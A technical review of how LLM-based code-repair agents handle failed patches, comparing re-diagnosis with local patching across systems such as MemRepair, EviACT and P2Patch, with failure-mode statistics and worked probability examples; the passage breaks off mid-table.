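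Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, propose a more flexible rule. Their system estimates what kind of failure has occurred, then chooses a response within a fixed budget. When several responses could work, it prefers local ones that use little of that budget, such as correcting a malformed request or switching to another tool. It does this only if the failure is narrow and the rest of its working state is still reliable. Otherwise it can make a new plan, accept a partial result or ask a person for help.

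Babu and Agrawal's condition matters for repair because the diagnosis is part of the working state. A patch that fails because of a missing import gives no reason to distrust the diagnosis. But if a patch does exactly what the plan said and the failure is unchanged, there is reason to distrust it, and under their condition the case for continuing to patch locally would be much weaker.

Babu and Agrawal, unlike Wei, tested their system, using 100 artificial tasks such as looking up orders and checking calculations. They introduced faults, including timeouts, malformed results and outdated documents. With one recovery attempt, their system completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 88.2% for a version that always made a new plan and 85.3% for one that only retried. With five attempts, all three completed more than 99%. In the main comparison of a smaller trial with a live language model, all three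 completed every task, so the trial could not show which method was better.

The results do not show that local repairs should come first. Babu and Agrawal did not test replanning before local repair, and full replanning beat simple retries at every matched budget. Retries led by less than one percentage point in the main comparison, where budgets were not matched. The retries in their system also differ from local patching, in which an executor can read a test failure and change its edit instead of repeating it. Unlike an artificial timeout, which may disappear on the next attempt, a wrong diagnosis persists until something revises it.

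### Who sees the failure in working tools

Several coding tools separate planning from editing, but more to make edits accurate than to help with recovery. The open-source coding assistant aider does this in its architect mode. In *The Architect/Editor Split*, timetobuildbob explains how another tool, gptme, adopted the same split. A strong model, the architect, writes a plan in prose and may not use tools or write code. A smaller, cheaper model, the editor, then makes the edits from that plan.

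According to timetobuildbob, strong reasoning models are worse than lighter editing models at reproducing the exact text that an edit has to match. The reasoning models quote lines that are not in the file, get the indentation wrong or edit slightly the wrong place. The post's explanation is that a model can know what to change and still fail to express the change correctly, which fits the failures Meta found when it changed the edit format.

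According to 0bserver07's notes on aider's source code, aider applies each edit, saves it in the project's history, and runs a linter (a program that checks code for likely mistakes) and the tests. If either check fails and the user agrees to another attempt, aider sends the error output back to the model as its next message. It does this at most three times before returning control to the user.

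It is unclear from either account which model receives that message in architect mode. The editor probably does, because the checks follow an edit and the editor writes the edits. If so, the default is local patching, with the cheaper model trying to correct the failure under the architect's original plan. This makes sense for a misplaced line or a missing import. But if the architect misunderstood the bug, catching the mistake would depend on the weaker model.

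Meta's Engineering Agent, which returns test results to its orchestrator, does not depend on the patcher to notice such a mistake.

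## The case for routing by the kind of failure

Meta's orchestrator receives the test results and must decide whether its instruction or the patcher's edit was at fault. Some repair systems use a rule instead, on the theory that the way a patch fails shows which stage went wrong. If that is true, a system can return wrong diagnoses to the planner and bad edits to the executor, and investigate again only when necessary.

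Routing by the kind of failure is easiest with security bugs, because their test gate, like Kumushi's, usually combines an exploit (an input or script that triggers the vulnerability) with the project's existing tests. If the exploit still works, the patch may have missed the cause. If the exploit no longer works but other tests now fail, the patch probably fixed the cause but broke something else.

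### Relocate or regenerate

*MemRepair* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a rule. Its system has a Locator that acts as the planner, a Patcher that acts as the executor, and a Verifier. The Locator reads the crash report from the exploit, identifies a file and a critical line, and explains the choice. The Patcher writes an edit for that location, and the Verifier runs the exploit and the existing tests on the patched code.

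If everything passes, the run ends. If the vulnerability persists, the Verifier treats the diagnosed root cause as wrong and returns "relocate", which sends the failure back to the Locator with the new crash report. If the vulnerability is gone but existing tests now fail, it returns "regenerate", and the Patcher revises the patch for the same location. Before each new attempt, the system restores the original code and condenses the logs into a summary of the files visited, the edits made and the errors. It stops after three failed patches.

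MemRepair also has three memories of past repairs. The first holds 14,063 published vulnerability fixes. The second holds the system's own successful repairs, each with a note on why it worked. The third pairs failed patches with the changes that made them succeed, and the Patcher consults it only after a failure. On SEC-Bench, a benchmark of memory-safety vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, the third memory grew to 86 entries while the system made 116 successful repairs. This suggests that many of the successes followed at least one failed patch, so the routing rule often had a chance to help.

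### What the ablation measures

Liu and colleagues tested versions of MemRepair on 200 SEC-Bench tasks. For comparison, they ran OpenHands, a general coding agent, with the same model (DeepSeek-v3.2) and a tool that runs the same checks. OpenHands chose its own next step after a failure, without a relocate-or-regenerate rule.

In the table, a patch has the right location if it changes every file that the developers' own patch changed.

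| Version | Resolved | Right location, fixed | Right location, not fixed | Wrong location, fixed | Wrong location, not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MemRepair | 58.0% | 86 | 34 | 30 | 50 |
| Routing and failure-to-success memory | 50.5% | 66 | 30 | 35 | 69 |
| Routing and memory of its own successes | 48.0% | 77 | 38 | 19 | 66 |
| Routing and published fixes | 42.0% | 63 | 41 | 21 | 75 |
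| Routing signals only | 36.0% | 57 | 43 | 15 | 85 |
| OpenHands with the same test tool | 38.5% | 65 | 61 | 12 | 62 |

The version with only the routing signals resolved 72 tasks, five fewer than OpenHands, a difference small enough to be chance. It also reached the right location in fewer tasks, 100 compared with 126, although we would expect a relocate order to help most with finding the location. Part of that gap may come from the measure, since an agent that edits many files is more likely to include the right ones.

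Adding the failure-to-success memory raised the number of resolved tasks from 72 to 101, although the number of tasks with the right location fell slightly, from 100 to 96. Knowing how a similar failed patch was eventually fixed seems to have helped more than being told which stage should act next.

However, no version in the ablation removes only the relocate branch, so the ablation doesn't show that the branch is useless. To measure its value, the researchers would have to compare the full system with one that always regenerates at the original location, with the same memories and number of attempts. A version that always relocates would test the other branch. Without these comparisons, we can't tell how much the routing rule contributes to the 58.0%, if anything. It's also possible that routing works only when the next agent has enough information to use it.

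### Correct diagnoses that the rule sends back

In the payments example, MemRepair's rule would have worked well after the first failure, because the total was unchanged and the system would have looked for another location. But a correct diagnosis with a mistyped edit could have produced the same test output, and the system would have started a new search then too.

Liu and colleagues describe a real bug, CVE-2023-0841 in the multimedia program GPAC, that exposes the same weakness. GPAC adds 10 to a size and requests a buffer that large. If the size is close to the largest number the variable can hold, the sum wraps around to a small number and the program gets a tiny buffer. It later copies the full data into that buffer and writes past the end. OpenHands fixed the overflow where the program requests the buffer, but left the later copy unguarded.

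OpenHands had found the cause but carried out only part of the repair. If the exploit still worked on that patch, MemRepair's Verifier would classify the failure as a wrong root cause. In its own run, MemRepair avoided the problem by adding a size check before the copy, because its memories included a warning that checking the buffer request is not enough.

A relocate order might lead to a good patch here, since a new crash report could point the Locator to the copy. But MemRepair has already restored the original code, so the Patcher may guard the copy and omit the first half of the repair. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) describes a vulnerability-repair system that reduces this risk. After a failed exploit check, the system applies its best failing patch to the program before searching for the location again, so the new search starts from the partial repair.

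This kind of misrouting is probably common. In *EviACT*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed runs of their own repair system. In 45% of them, the system had missed the code that needed to change, and in another 39% it had found the right code but made the wrong change. Both mistakes normally leave the original test failing, so a rule that always attributes the failure to the location would be wrong in nearly half of those cases. Only 13.5% of the runs ended with a patch that passed the original test but broke others, which is the situation "regenerate" is meant for. The system had already used up its chances to recover in these runs, so the proportions after a first failed patch could differ.

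*BLAgent* (2026) reports a more lopsided split after supplying its search tool's file locations to Agentless, a repair pipeline with fixed stages. Agentless had been given the right file for 158 of the 177 bugs it failed to fix. This is limited evidence of a correct diagnosis, because Agentless could still have chosen the wrong function or line within the file.

The two-way rule also has no branch for a patch that never runs. *AgenticRepair* (2026) classifies 80 failed vulnerability repairs. In 53 of them the patch was in an invalid format, and in only 25 the patched program was still vulnerable. A patch that cannot be applied leaves the vulnerability in place, so MemRepair's rule, read literally, would start a new search because of a formatting error. Such failures are easy to separate, but this helps only if the system then handles them differently. PracRepair, as Cheng and colleagues describe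 it, recognizes compile errors but still returns them to diagnosis.

### Patches that never reach the rule

A routing rule can act only on patches that fail. In CVE-2022-32414, a bug in the JavaScript interpreter njs, one part of the program creates an invalid object and another part crashes when it uses the object. The developers fixed the bug where the object is created. MemRepair added a guard where the program crashes, which is a symptom fix. The patch blocked the exploit and passed the existing tests, so the Verifier accepted it.

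Liu and colleagues consider the two fixes equivalent in behaviour, which may be true on the path the exploit takes. But the Verifier could not check other paths, so it would have accepted the guard even if the invalid object could still cause harm elsewhere. MemRepair also stores accepted patches as examples for later repairs, so one symptom fix could lead to others.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a patch that blocks one exploit fails to stop another. One agent writes an exploit, and a second writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then attacks the patched program with the aim of finding a different exploit of the same vulnerability. It found at least one in 41 of 101 runs. The researchers did not automatically check that each new exploit was different in substance, so some may have been variations on the original. Even so, a system that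 accepted the first patch to block the original exploit would have accepted all 41 of those patches.

They also give an example from human developers. A Java library called plexus-utils unpacked archives without checking where the files would go, so a malicious archive could write outside the intended directory. In 2016, the developers added a check that each file's path began with that directory's path. This blocked the reported attack, but the check compared only characters, so if the intended directory was `/tmp/x/target`, a file in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` also passed. The developers closed the gap more than nine years later by requiring a separator after the directory name.

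The developers had correctly understood the weakness and put the check in the right place, but they got its boundary wrong. If the original attack had been the only test, MemRepair's rule would have recorded a success. *ContraFix* (2026) describes a partial safeguard, which is to test each patch against the original exploit and all available variants of the same crash.

When P2Patch finds a new exploit, it returns the patch to the patching agent. This is the opposite of MemRepair's response to a vulnerability that persists, and it worked well. Every run that reached the patching stage produced a patch that passed the automated checks, with at most two corrections for each set of checks, although human reviewers later rejected one patch. P2Patch blocked an average of 84.7% of the held-out exploits that the developers' official fixes block, compared with 78.1% for an agent that patched once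 without any exploit.

That result does not show that MemRepair should remove its relocate branch. P2Patch received the suspected locations at the start, so it had less need to search for them. Its patching agent was also a general coding agent, Claude Code, which could read more of the program and revise its diagnosis without formally returning to the diagnosis stage.

### Waiting for repeated failures

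EviACT's rule gives the executor more time. If a patch doesn't apply or compile, EviACT sends the error back to the patching agent. It does the same the first time a patch fails the target test, which reproduces the bug. It returns to localization only when patches for the same suspected code keep failing that test. In one run without EviACT's checks, the agent made 19 failed attempts on the wrong file before it ran out of budget.

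Meng and colleagues also report how much returning to localization contributed. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, the system with DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned to localization in about 15% of tasks (roughly 45) and then resolved 24% of those (about 11), which accounts for 3.6 percentage points of its 81.0% total. This measures a relocate branch more directly than anything in the MemRepair experiments, but it probably overestimates the branch's contribution, since further patching at the old location might have resolved some of the 11.

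The researchers also tested whether a system should enforce its checks or leave the decision to the agent. An advisory version ran the same checks and showed the agent the results, but never stopped it from moving to the next stage. It resolved 72.7% of the tasks, 8.3 points fewer than the version with enforced checks, and cost more per task ($0.034 versus $0.01). This is good evidence that agents don't always act sensibly on test results, but weaker evidence for a fixed routing rule, because enforcement also confined the agent to the suspected code and prevented patches that didn't compile from being tested.

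### Letting an agent judge the failure

Xu and colleagues tested a multi-agent system that relies on judgement instead of a fixed rule. Its Reflection Agent looks for a missed cause, a new vulnerable path or broken behaviour, so it covers more cases than the two-way rule. It can also read the patch and the error messages before it decides.

The results don't show a clear benefit. With GPT-5, the multi-agent system repaired 13 of the 19 Java vulnerabilities, while the single agent and the fixed workflow repaired 12 each. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the multi-agent system repaired 8, the fixed workflow 10, and the single agent 13. Claude Code, also using Sonnet 4.5, repaired 16.

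The Reflection Agent also had few chances to make a difference. It never ran in 8 of the 13 successful repairs with GPT-5. The table shows the other five repairs and how many tokens (the units in which models process text) each GPT-5 system used.

| Vulnerability | Reflection calls | Root-cause calls | Tokens, multi-agent | Tokens, single agent | Tokens, fixed workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
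| Compress 3 | 4 | 1 | 254,650 | 18,218 | 3,585 |
| Compress 7 | 1 | 1 | 93,256 | Not repaired | 30,033 |
| Tika 5 | 3 | 9 | 192,696 | 6,964 | 2,905 |
| Tika 6 | 9 | 3 | 476,454 | Not repaired | Not repaired |
| ZooKeeper 1 | 15 | 3 | 585,606 | 9,317 | 2,856 |

The fixed workflow, the design closest to local patching, repaired four of these five vulnerabilities and used far fewer tokens each time. Tika 6 is the only one that the multi-agent system alone repaired with GPT-5. The multi-agent system took 60 agent calls and about 53 minutes to repair ZooKeeper 1, while the fixed workflow took 12 minutes. The systems differ in more than their response to failure, so reflection alone doesn't account for the extra tokens and time.

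Reflection did not usually lead to a completely new diagnosis. On Compress 3, the system called its root-cause agent once and its Reflection Agent four times before reaching a working patch. On Tika 5, however, it called the root-cause agent nine times. On two other Tika tasks that it failed to repair, it kept returning to the agent that retrieves code and never settled on a location. Relying on an agent's judgement can therefore lead to the same unproductive searching as following a bad rule.

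All the systems in this study received the code change that had introduced the vulnerability, which is a strong clue to its location. The Reflection Agent therefore had fewer wrong diagnoses to catch. Xu and colleagues also counted the agent's calls but did not measure how often its judgements were correct, which we would need to know to compare it with a fixed rule.

### Asking whether the patch partly helped

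A system that only checks whether the original test passes can miss signs of progress. PracRepair's first change to Compress-21 removed one error and uncovered another because a later write also needed to change. A pass/fail rule would have treated this partly correct patch like one that had no effect.

*RESKILL* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) repairs written instructions, called skills, rather than code. The skills guide an agent through household tasks in a text-based simulation or through recipes in a crafting game. After a failed retest, the system assesses progress directly by having a language model explain whether the repair missed the problem, partly helped or exposed a new failure.

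RESKILL keeps several possible explanations of the failure, each with a weight, instead of choosing between two stages. It then picks the repair that addresses the greatest total weight. After a failed retest, explanations that still fit keep their old weights, and any new explanations share a weight equal to the total that the failed repair addressed. RESKILL then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

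Suppose two explanations each have a weight of 0.5 and the chosen repair addresses both. If the retest fails and the model finds one new explanation while keeping the old ones, the new one starts with a weight of 1. After rescaling, it has 0.5 and the old ones have 0.25 each. If the repair had addressed only one of the old explanations, the new one would have started with 0.5, and all three would have ended at one-third. The explanation that the failed repair addressed still has the same weight as the other old one, which is sensible because the explanation may have been right and the repair badly written.

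Deng and colleagues compared RESKILL with two simpler methods in six settings, pairing three small models with each of the two environments. One method wrote a new repair directly from each failure, and the other first listed possible explanations. RESKILL had the highest final success rate in every setting, by an average of 3.7 percentage points over direct repair and 3.3 over repair with explanations. Much of the average gain over direct repair comes from one model in the crafting game, which gained 11.9 points, while the gain in the other five settings averaged 2.1.

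Listing explanations alone did not reliably help. In the household tasks, it did slightly worse than direct repair with all three models. RESKILL's advantage may come from its question about the failed repair, but RESKILL also considered several candidate repairs in each round, while the simpler methods wrote only one. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. It also used models with at most 4 billion parameters, which are much smaller than those that usually repair code.

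## How much a failed test says against the diagnosis

Sending a failed patch back to the planner makes sense if the failure is good evidence that the diagnosis was wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how often patches based on a correct diagnosis also fail.

### Five causes of a failed patch

A patch can fail its tests for at least five reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

- The diagnosis is wrong, as when the planner in the payments example blamed the summing loop. Re-diagnosis could cure this.
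- The diagnosis is right but the fix strategy is wrong. The planner needs to write a new plan, but it can keep its explanation of the bug.
- The plan is sound but the executor writes faulty code. Another edit could cure this.
- The test is wrong or too specific and rejects correct patches. Someone has to correct the test, or the executor has to work out what it demands.
- The environment is broken, perhaps because a software package is missing. The system has to repair its own setup.

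In the last three cases, re-diagnosis can do harm because the planner may abandon a correct explanation. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 did this. The bug was in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GPT-5 correctly concluded that the code had to sort a list of cluster centres. Its editing command matched nothing in the file, so the code stayed the same, but the command still reported success. When the test failed again, GPT-5 treated its diagnosis as wrong and switched to a worse fix. Comparing the file before and after the edit would have shown that the failure had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

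### Shares measured in 2025

A wrong diagnosis was the most common cause of failure in a study of regression bugs, which are faults introduced by a change to working code. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on repairing 200 such bugs in Java and Python, giving it test feedback and the change that had introduced each bug. Two of the researchers sorted 59 unsuccessful repairs by cause, with fairly good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement).

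They attributed 26 of the 59 cases (44.07%) to a wrong diagnosis and 14 (23.73%) to a weak test suite. In another 12 (20.34%), the model lacked information it needed for the fix, and in 7 (11.86%) it changed too much code.

The 44% figure is not the share of failed tests caused by a wrong diagnosis, because three of the four groups the researchers sampled contained incorrect patches that had passed the tests. These include the 14 in the weak-test category, which passed by definition. The "wrong diagnosis" category is also broad, covering incorrect fix logic as well as incorrect locations.

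In one of the 12 cases of missing information, the model's patches failed repeatedly even though its diagnosis was good. The model found the right part of the method and identified what was missing, but it was given only that method. It used classes that did not exist and a language feature that the project's version of Java does not support. Nearly all of its 50 attempts failed to compile. A planner with access to the whole repository could have supplied the missing details without changing the diagnosis.

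Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, separate these causes more carefully. They studied 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified that at least one of three tools had failed to resolve. Two of the tools, OpenHands and Tools Claude, are agents, and the third is Agentless. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers identified 342 failures, because one issue could have several, and sorted them into nine main categories. Three distinctions matter most for routing:

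- In a localization failure, the tool changes the wrong code. For example, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashed when it received an empty list of values, and the tool patched that function. The fault was in the code that had passed it the empty list.
- In a fix-strategy defect, the tool finds the relevant code but takes the wrong approach. Django did not cancel password-reset links when a user changed email address. The tool's fix read a field called `email`, although Django allows projects to give that field another name.
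- In an implementation defect, the strategy is sound but the code has technical errors. In another Django task, the tool removed a check that was too strict and did not handle the empty directories that the check had excluded.

Localization failed in 51.3% of Agentless's failed issues. The two agents had more trouble testing and revising their patches, which went wrong in 49.1% of OpenHands's failed issues and 51.7% of Tools Claude's. For OpenHands, the share of failures at this stage rose from 27% on easy issues to 64% on hard ones. Even so, Liu and colleagues conclude that implementing the fix was the main bottleneck for all three tools.

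They also estimate that the underlying cause is flawed reasoning in about 65% of cases, missing knowledge in 25% and problems with the environment in 10%. "Flawed reasoning" could mean that the planner misread the bug or that the executor repeated a bad edit, so we can't tell from the 65% figure how often to reopen the diagnosis.

### Failures with newer models

The closest comparison with newer models is the study by Jiang and colleagues, who ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three times on each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using a very simple agent. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed. The researchers traced each failure to the earliest decisive mistake and gave it a single label. The table's last column is an inference from their category definitions, since they did not test re-diagnosis.

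| Where the attempt went wrong | Failed attempts | Could a new diagnosis help? |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the problem or followed a misleading hint | 71 (29.2%) | Often |
| Missed some of the code that had to change | 17 (7.0%) | Yes |
| Right code, but a wrong or incomplete fix | 90 (37.0%) | Sometimes, but a new plan may be enough |
| Editing command failed | 4 (1.6%) | No |
| Tests rejected a reasonable patch | 40 (16.5%) | No |
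| Side effects elsewhere, or code that ran at the wrong time | 21 (8.6%) | Rarely |

A wrong diagnosis caused 7% of the failures if only missed code counts as one, and 36% if every misunderstanding counts too. Most failures had another cause under either definition.

Localization was a much larger problem for EviACT, which missed the code that needed to change in 45% of the failed runs Meng and colleagues examined. Part of the gap may come from labeling, since Jiang and colleagues could have counted an edit to the wrong file as a misunderstanding if the agent made it after misreading the bug report. The systems also differ, since EviACT restricts its agent to the suspected code. MemRepair's share was higher still, at about 60%. In 50 of its 84 failures, it did not change all the files that the developers had changed.

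Easily recognized failures seem to be rare by the end of a run. In *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a specialized business-software language, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 176 of 505 trials. Only 10 of those patches (5.7%) did not build, while 78 (44.3%) changed the right region but made the wrong fix. In *SWE-Next* (2026), unresolved problems with the environment or test setup account for 2.4% of failed runs.

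The test result alone usually does not show which of the remaining causes is responsible. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) classifies 126 unresolved issues by their test results. In 115 of them (91.3%), the patch applied cleanly but the target tests still failed, which could result from a wrong diagnosis, a bad strategy or a coding mistake.

These shares all describe finished runs, which is a problem for a rule that has to be applied after the first failed patch. A forgotten import that the executor fixes in the next round is never counted. Jiang and colleagues note that their models usually got past editing problems by trying again. The counts also leave out wrong diagnoses that a model later corrected, but simple slips are probably easier to correct, so slips should make up a larger share of first failures than these figures suggest.

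A patch can also contain several mistakes. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the written reasoning of four open-weight models on SWE-bench Pro, where patches are often hundreds of lines long. They traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches (67.6%) to at least one false claim about the code or the task.

Many of these claims are narrower than a diagnosis. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a method to reject invalid settings and assumed the program would call it. The program checked only the top-level sections of its configuration, so the method never ran.

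The researchers then replayed the runs and corrected the false claims just before the model submitted its patch. When they corrected one claim at a time, the model fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 cases (89.0%). But correcting all the linked claims in a run produced a passing patch in only 22 of the 127 runs, often because the patch had other defects. A patch can therefore still fail after a re-diagnosis has corrected a real mistake. A planner would usually do worse than these researchers, who had already worked out how to repair each patch.

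### When the test is at fault

One of the 40 reasonable patches that tests rejected was meant to make Django pass certain options to a new Python process. Gemini's patch passed `-X` and `utf8` as separate items, which Python treats the same as `-Xutf8`, but the test accepted only the combined form. The agent could not see this test. In a repair loop with a visible test gate, the executor could have read the expected value and matched it with one more edit.

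A test that the repair system writes for itself can be more damaging, because it may fail even when the patch is correct. Repeated failures would then push a planner away from a correct diagnosis. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports an experiment that gave an agent tests from three automatic generators. The agent resolved 74 issues without them and 71, 71 and 73 with them. On issues where the generated test still failed after the correct fix, the agent did worse with each generator's tests than without them.

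Tests written to catch more bad patches can have a similar flaw. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes strengthened tests for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A manual check found that the tests for 53 of them (10.6%) required details specific to the developers' patch.

### Calculating the probability of a wrong diagnosis

An example with invented numbers shows how much one failure should change our confidence in a diagnosis. Suppose the planner's diagnosis is wrong with probability 0.4, and a patch fails with probability 0.45 if the diagnosis is right and 0.85 if it is wrong. The last probability is below 1 because a patch can pass the tests without fixing the cause.

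In 100 such repairs, 40 start with a wrong diagnosis, and 34 of those patches fail. The other 60 start with a right diagnosis, and 27 of those patches fail. That makes 61 failures, 34 of them with a wrong diagnosis:

P(wrong diagnosis | failed patch) = 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.27) = 0.34 / 0.61 ≈ 56%

One failure raises the probability of a wrong diagnosis from 40% to 56%, which is still close to even. Each failure multiplies the odds of a wrong diagnosis by 0.85/0.45, or about 1.9, so a second failure raises the probability to about 70% and a third to about 82%. If the first patch passes instead, the probability falls from 40% to about 15%, since 6 of the 39 patches that pass come from a wrong diagnosis.

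A compile error is not evidence against the diagnosis if it is equally likely whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. Suppose 10% of patches in each group fail to compile. The 100 repairs then produce 4 compile errors with a wrong diagnosis and 6 with a right one, so the probability of a wrong diagnosis stays at 40%. Similarly, GPT-5's failed editing command left the program unchanged, so the test would have failed again whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

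Counting compile errors separately also makes the other failures slightly more informative. If the original failure rates of 0.45 and 0.85 included those compile errors, the rates for patches that compile but fail a test are 0.35 and 0.75. A test failure then raises the probability of a wrong diagnosis to about 59%, instead of 56%.

The starting probability matters more. If the planner is wrong only 15% of the time and the failure rates stay the same, one failure raises the probability of a wrong diagnosis to 25%, and three failures raise it above 50%. A better planner therefore strengthens the case for trying another edit before re-diagnosing.

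### When attempts are not independent

The figures of 70% and 82% assume that attempts are independent given the diagnosis, which means that once we know whether the diagnosis is right, one patch's failure doesn't change the probability that the next will fail. This assumption is often false in real repair loops.

The executor may submit nearly the same patch again. Liu and colleagues found agents that kept making trivial changes, such as renaming a variable, without fixing the defect. If the second and third patches behave exactly like the first, their failures add no information, and the probability stays at 56%.

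A bad test has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose one test in ten rejects every patch, and attempts are independent when the test is sound. Three failures then raise the probability of a wrong diagnosis to 71% instead of 82%. They also raise the probability that the test is bad from 10% to 27%. After several failures, the system therefore has reason to check the test as well as the diagnosis.

| Failed patches so far | Independent attempts | Same patch every time | One test in ten rejects every patch | Independent attempts, better planner |
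|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 53% | 25% |
| 2 | 70% | 56% | 64% | 39% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 71% | 54% |

Repeated attempts can also fail because the bug is hard. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini solved 69 of the 100 tasks in all three runs, 7 in one or two runs, and 24 in none. If every run had the same independent 27% chance of failing, we would expect only about two tasks to fail all three times. Gemini could have made a new diagnosis in each run, since the runs were separate. Some bugs are probably hard to fix even with the right diagnosis, so repeated failures on them are weaker evidence against the diagnosis than the simple calculation implies.

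Dependence between attempts can also make a later failure more informative. An executor with a correct diagnosis should be able to learn from the first test output. Suppose that lowers its chance of failing again from 0.45 to 0.25, while an executor with a wrong diagnosis still fails with probability 0.85. Two failures then raise the probability of a wrong diagnosis to about 81%, compared with 70% for independent attempts. A second failure is therefore stronger evidence of a wrong diagnosis when the executor had useful feedback and made a substantially different edit.

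## Whether local patching leads to symptom fixes

If a patch based on a wrong diagnosis passes, the loop ends before any routing rule can correct the diagnosis. The main objection to local patching is that such symptom fixes make up a growing share of passing patches the longer an executor keeps editing. There is good evidence that wrong patches often pass the tests an agent runs, but much less that their share grows from round to round or that re-diagnosis would prevent that growth.

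### How an executor drifts

Before the first patch, the executor has only the diagnosis to guide its edits. After a failure, it also has the test output, which is much easier to check edits against. In the payments example, the executor can see within seconds whether an edit produces the expected total of 300, but it has no equally quick way to check whether the fault is really in the total. Its goal can easily shift from repairing the cause to producing 300.

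The next edits then tend to stay close to the visible failure. The test output and the diagnosis both point to the function that returned the wrong total, and nothing the executor has received points to the file reader. Crashes have a similar effect, because a crash report names the line where the program stopped, and a guard on that line is often the shortest edit that prevents the crash.

Finally, the loop ends as soon as a fix passes. Adding a special case for the last row and repairing the reader both produce 300, so the system keeps whichever one the executor tries first. An executor that is editing the total will probably try the special case first, and the system then never examines the reader.

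### Drift from selection alone

The share of symptom fixes can rise even if the executor behaves the same way in every round. Correctly diagnosed bugs get passing patches more often, so they leave the loop sooner, and a growing share of the remaining bugs have wrong diagnoses.

The earlier invented example, in which the first diagnosis is wrong 40% of the time, illustrates the size of the effect. To match the earlier failure rates, suppose a right diagnosis leads to a correct patch with probability 0.50 and to a passing symptom fix with probability 0.05. A wrong diagnosis never leads to a correct patch but leads to a passing symptom fix with probability 0.15.

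Out of 1,000 repairs, 600 start with a correct diagnosis and produce 300 correct patches and 30 symptom fixes in the first round. The other 400 produce 60 symptom fixes. That makes 90 symptom fixes among 390 passing patches, or 23%. The executor then retries the remaining 610 bugs with the same diagnoses and the same probabilities.

| Round | Right diagnosis at the start | Wrong diagnosis at the start | Correct patches | Symptom fixes that pass | Symptom fixes as a share of passing patches |
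|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 300 | 90 | 23% |
| 2 | 270 | 340 | 135 | 65 | 32% |
| 3 | 122 | 289 | 61 | 49 | 45% |

The share in any round depends only on the odds of a wrong diagnosis at its start. If those odds are *x*, then:

share of symptom fixes = (0.05 + 0.15*x*) / (0.55 + 0.15*x*)

As before, each failed round multiplies the odds by about 1.9, so they rise from 0.67 to 1.26 and then 2.38.

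Rounds two and three still add 196 correct patches, along with 114 symptom fixes. Over all three rounds, symptom fixes make up 29% of the passing patches, less than the 45% in the last round because most of the passes came early.

If the executor also learns how to satisfy the test, drift speeds up. Suppose its chance of passing the test under a wrong diagnosis rises from 0.15 to 0.25 and then 0.35, while everything else stays the same. The share of symptom fixes then rises from 23% to 42% to 61%.

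Re-diagnosis helps only if it changes wrong diagnoses. A planner that repeated its first answer after every failure would produce exactly the figures in the table. If the planner made a fresh diagnosis each time and was right 60% of the time regardless of earlier results, the share would stay at 23%. Real planners probably do worse in later rounds because the remaining bugs are harder.

Drift also depends on wrong diagnoses failing more often than right ones, which may not be true with a weak test gate. Suppose a wrong diagnosis leads to a passing symptom fix with probability 0.80. Symptom fixes are then 54% of the passing patches in round one, but only 36% in round two and 24% in round three, because most of the wrong diagnoses have already left the loop. The overall result is much worse, even though there is no drift. A high number of passing symptom fixes therefore doesn't show that local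 patching caused them.

### Wrong patches that pass the agent's own tests

Agents can make this kind of mistake even when the repair looks easy. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every agent failed on the same 55 tasks. In 12 of those, the developers' own fix changed at most ten lines in one file, and human annotators had estimated that each fix would take less than an hour.

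Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the best agents' patches for these 12 tasks with the developers' fixes. The agents had found the right file every time and edited it in ten of the tasks. The researchers attribute ten of the failures to poor judgement about the level or scope of the fix. In one of the other two, the agent abandoned a correct fix partway through, and in the other it didn't know the right typesetting commands.

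One of the ten involves matplotlib, a Python charting library. On some high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's dots per inch (DPI) and stores the original value separately. When a program saved a figure, matplotlib saved the doubled value, so each save and load doubled it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers added three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but tried to prevent it by changing four files that control the display.

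The agents' patches in these tasks passed the tests the agents ran, so they would not have triggered any routing rule. These failures are evidence about first diagnoses and weak tests, not about what to do after a patch fails its tests.

Only some of the ten are clearly symptom fixes. In one, the agent changed the code that called a faulty function instead of the function itself, and in another it changed the code that used a bad value instead of the code that produced it. Others are disagreements about scope, including one where the bug report's suggested fix differed from the developers' redesign. Some of the official tests may also have been too strict, like the tests that rejected reasonable patches in the study by Jiang and colleagues. We expect such tests to be especially common among tasks that no agent solves.

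*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between an agent's tests and the official ones on a larger scale. The researchers ran three coding agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks, with different limits on whether the agents could run code. For tasks that an agent failed both when it could test freely and when it was told not to run tests, they looked at the runs where the agent had tested its patch.

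| Agent and model | Failed runs in which the agent tested its patch | Runs with at least one passing test run |
|---|---|---|
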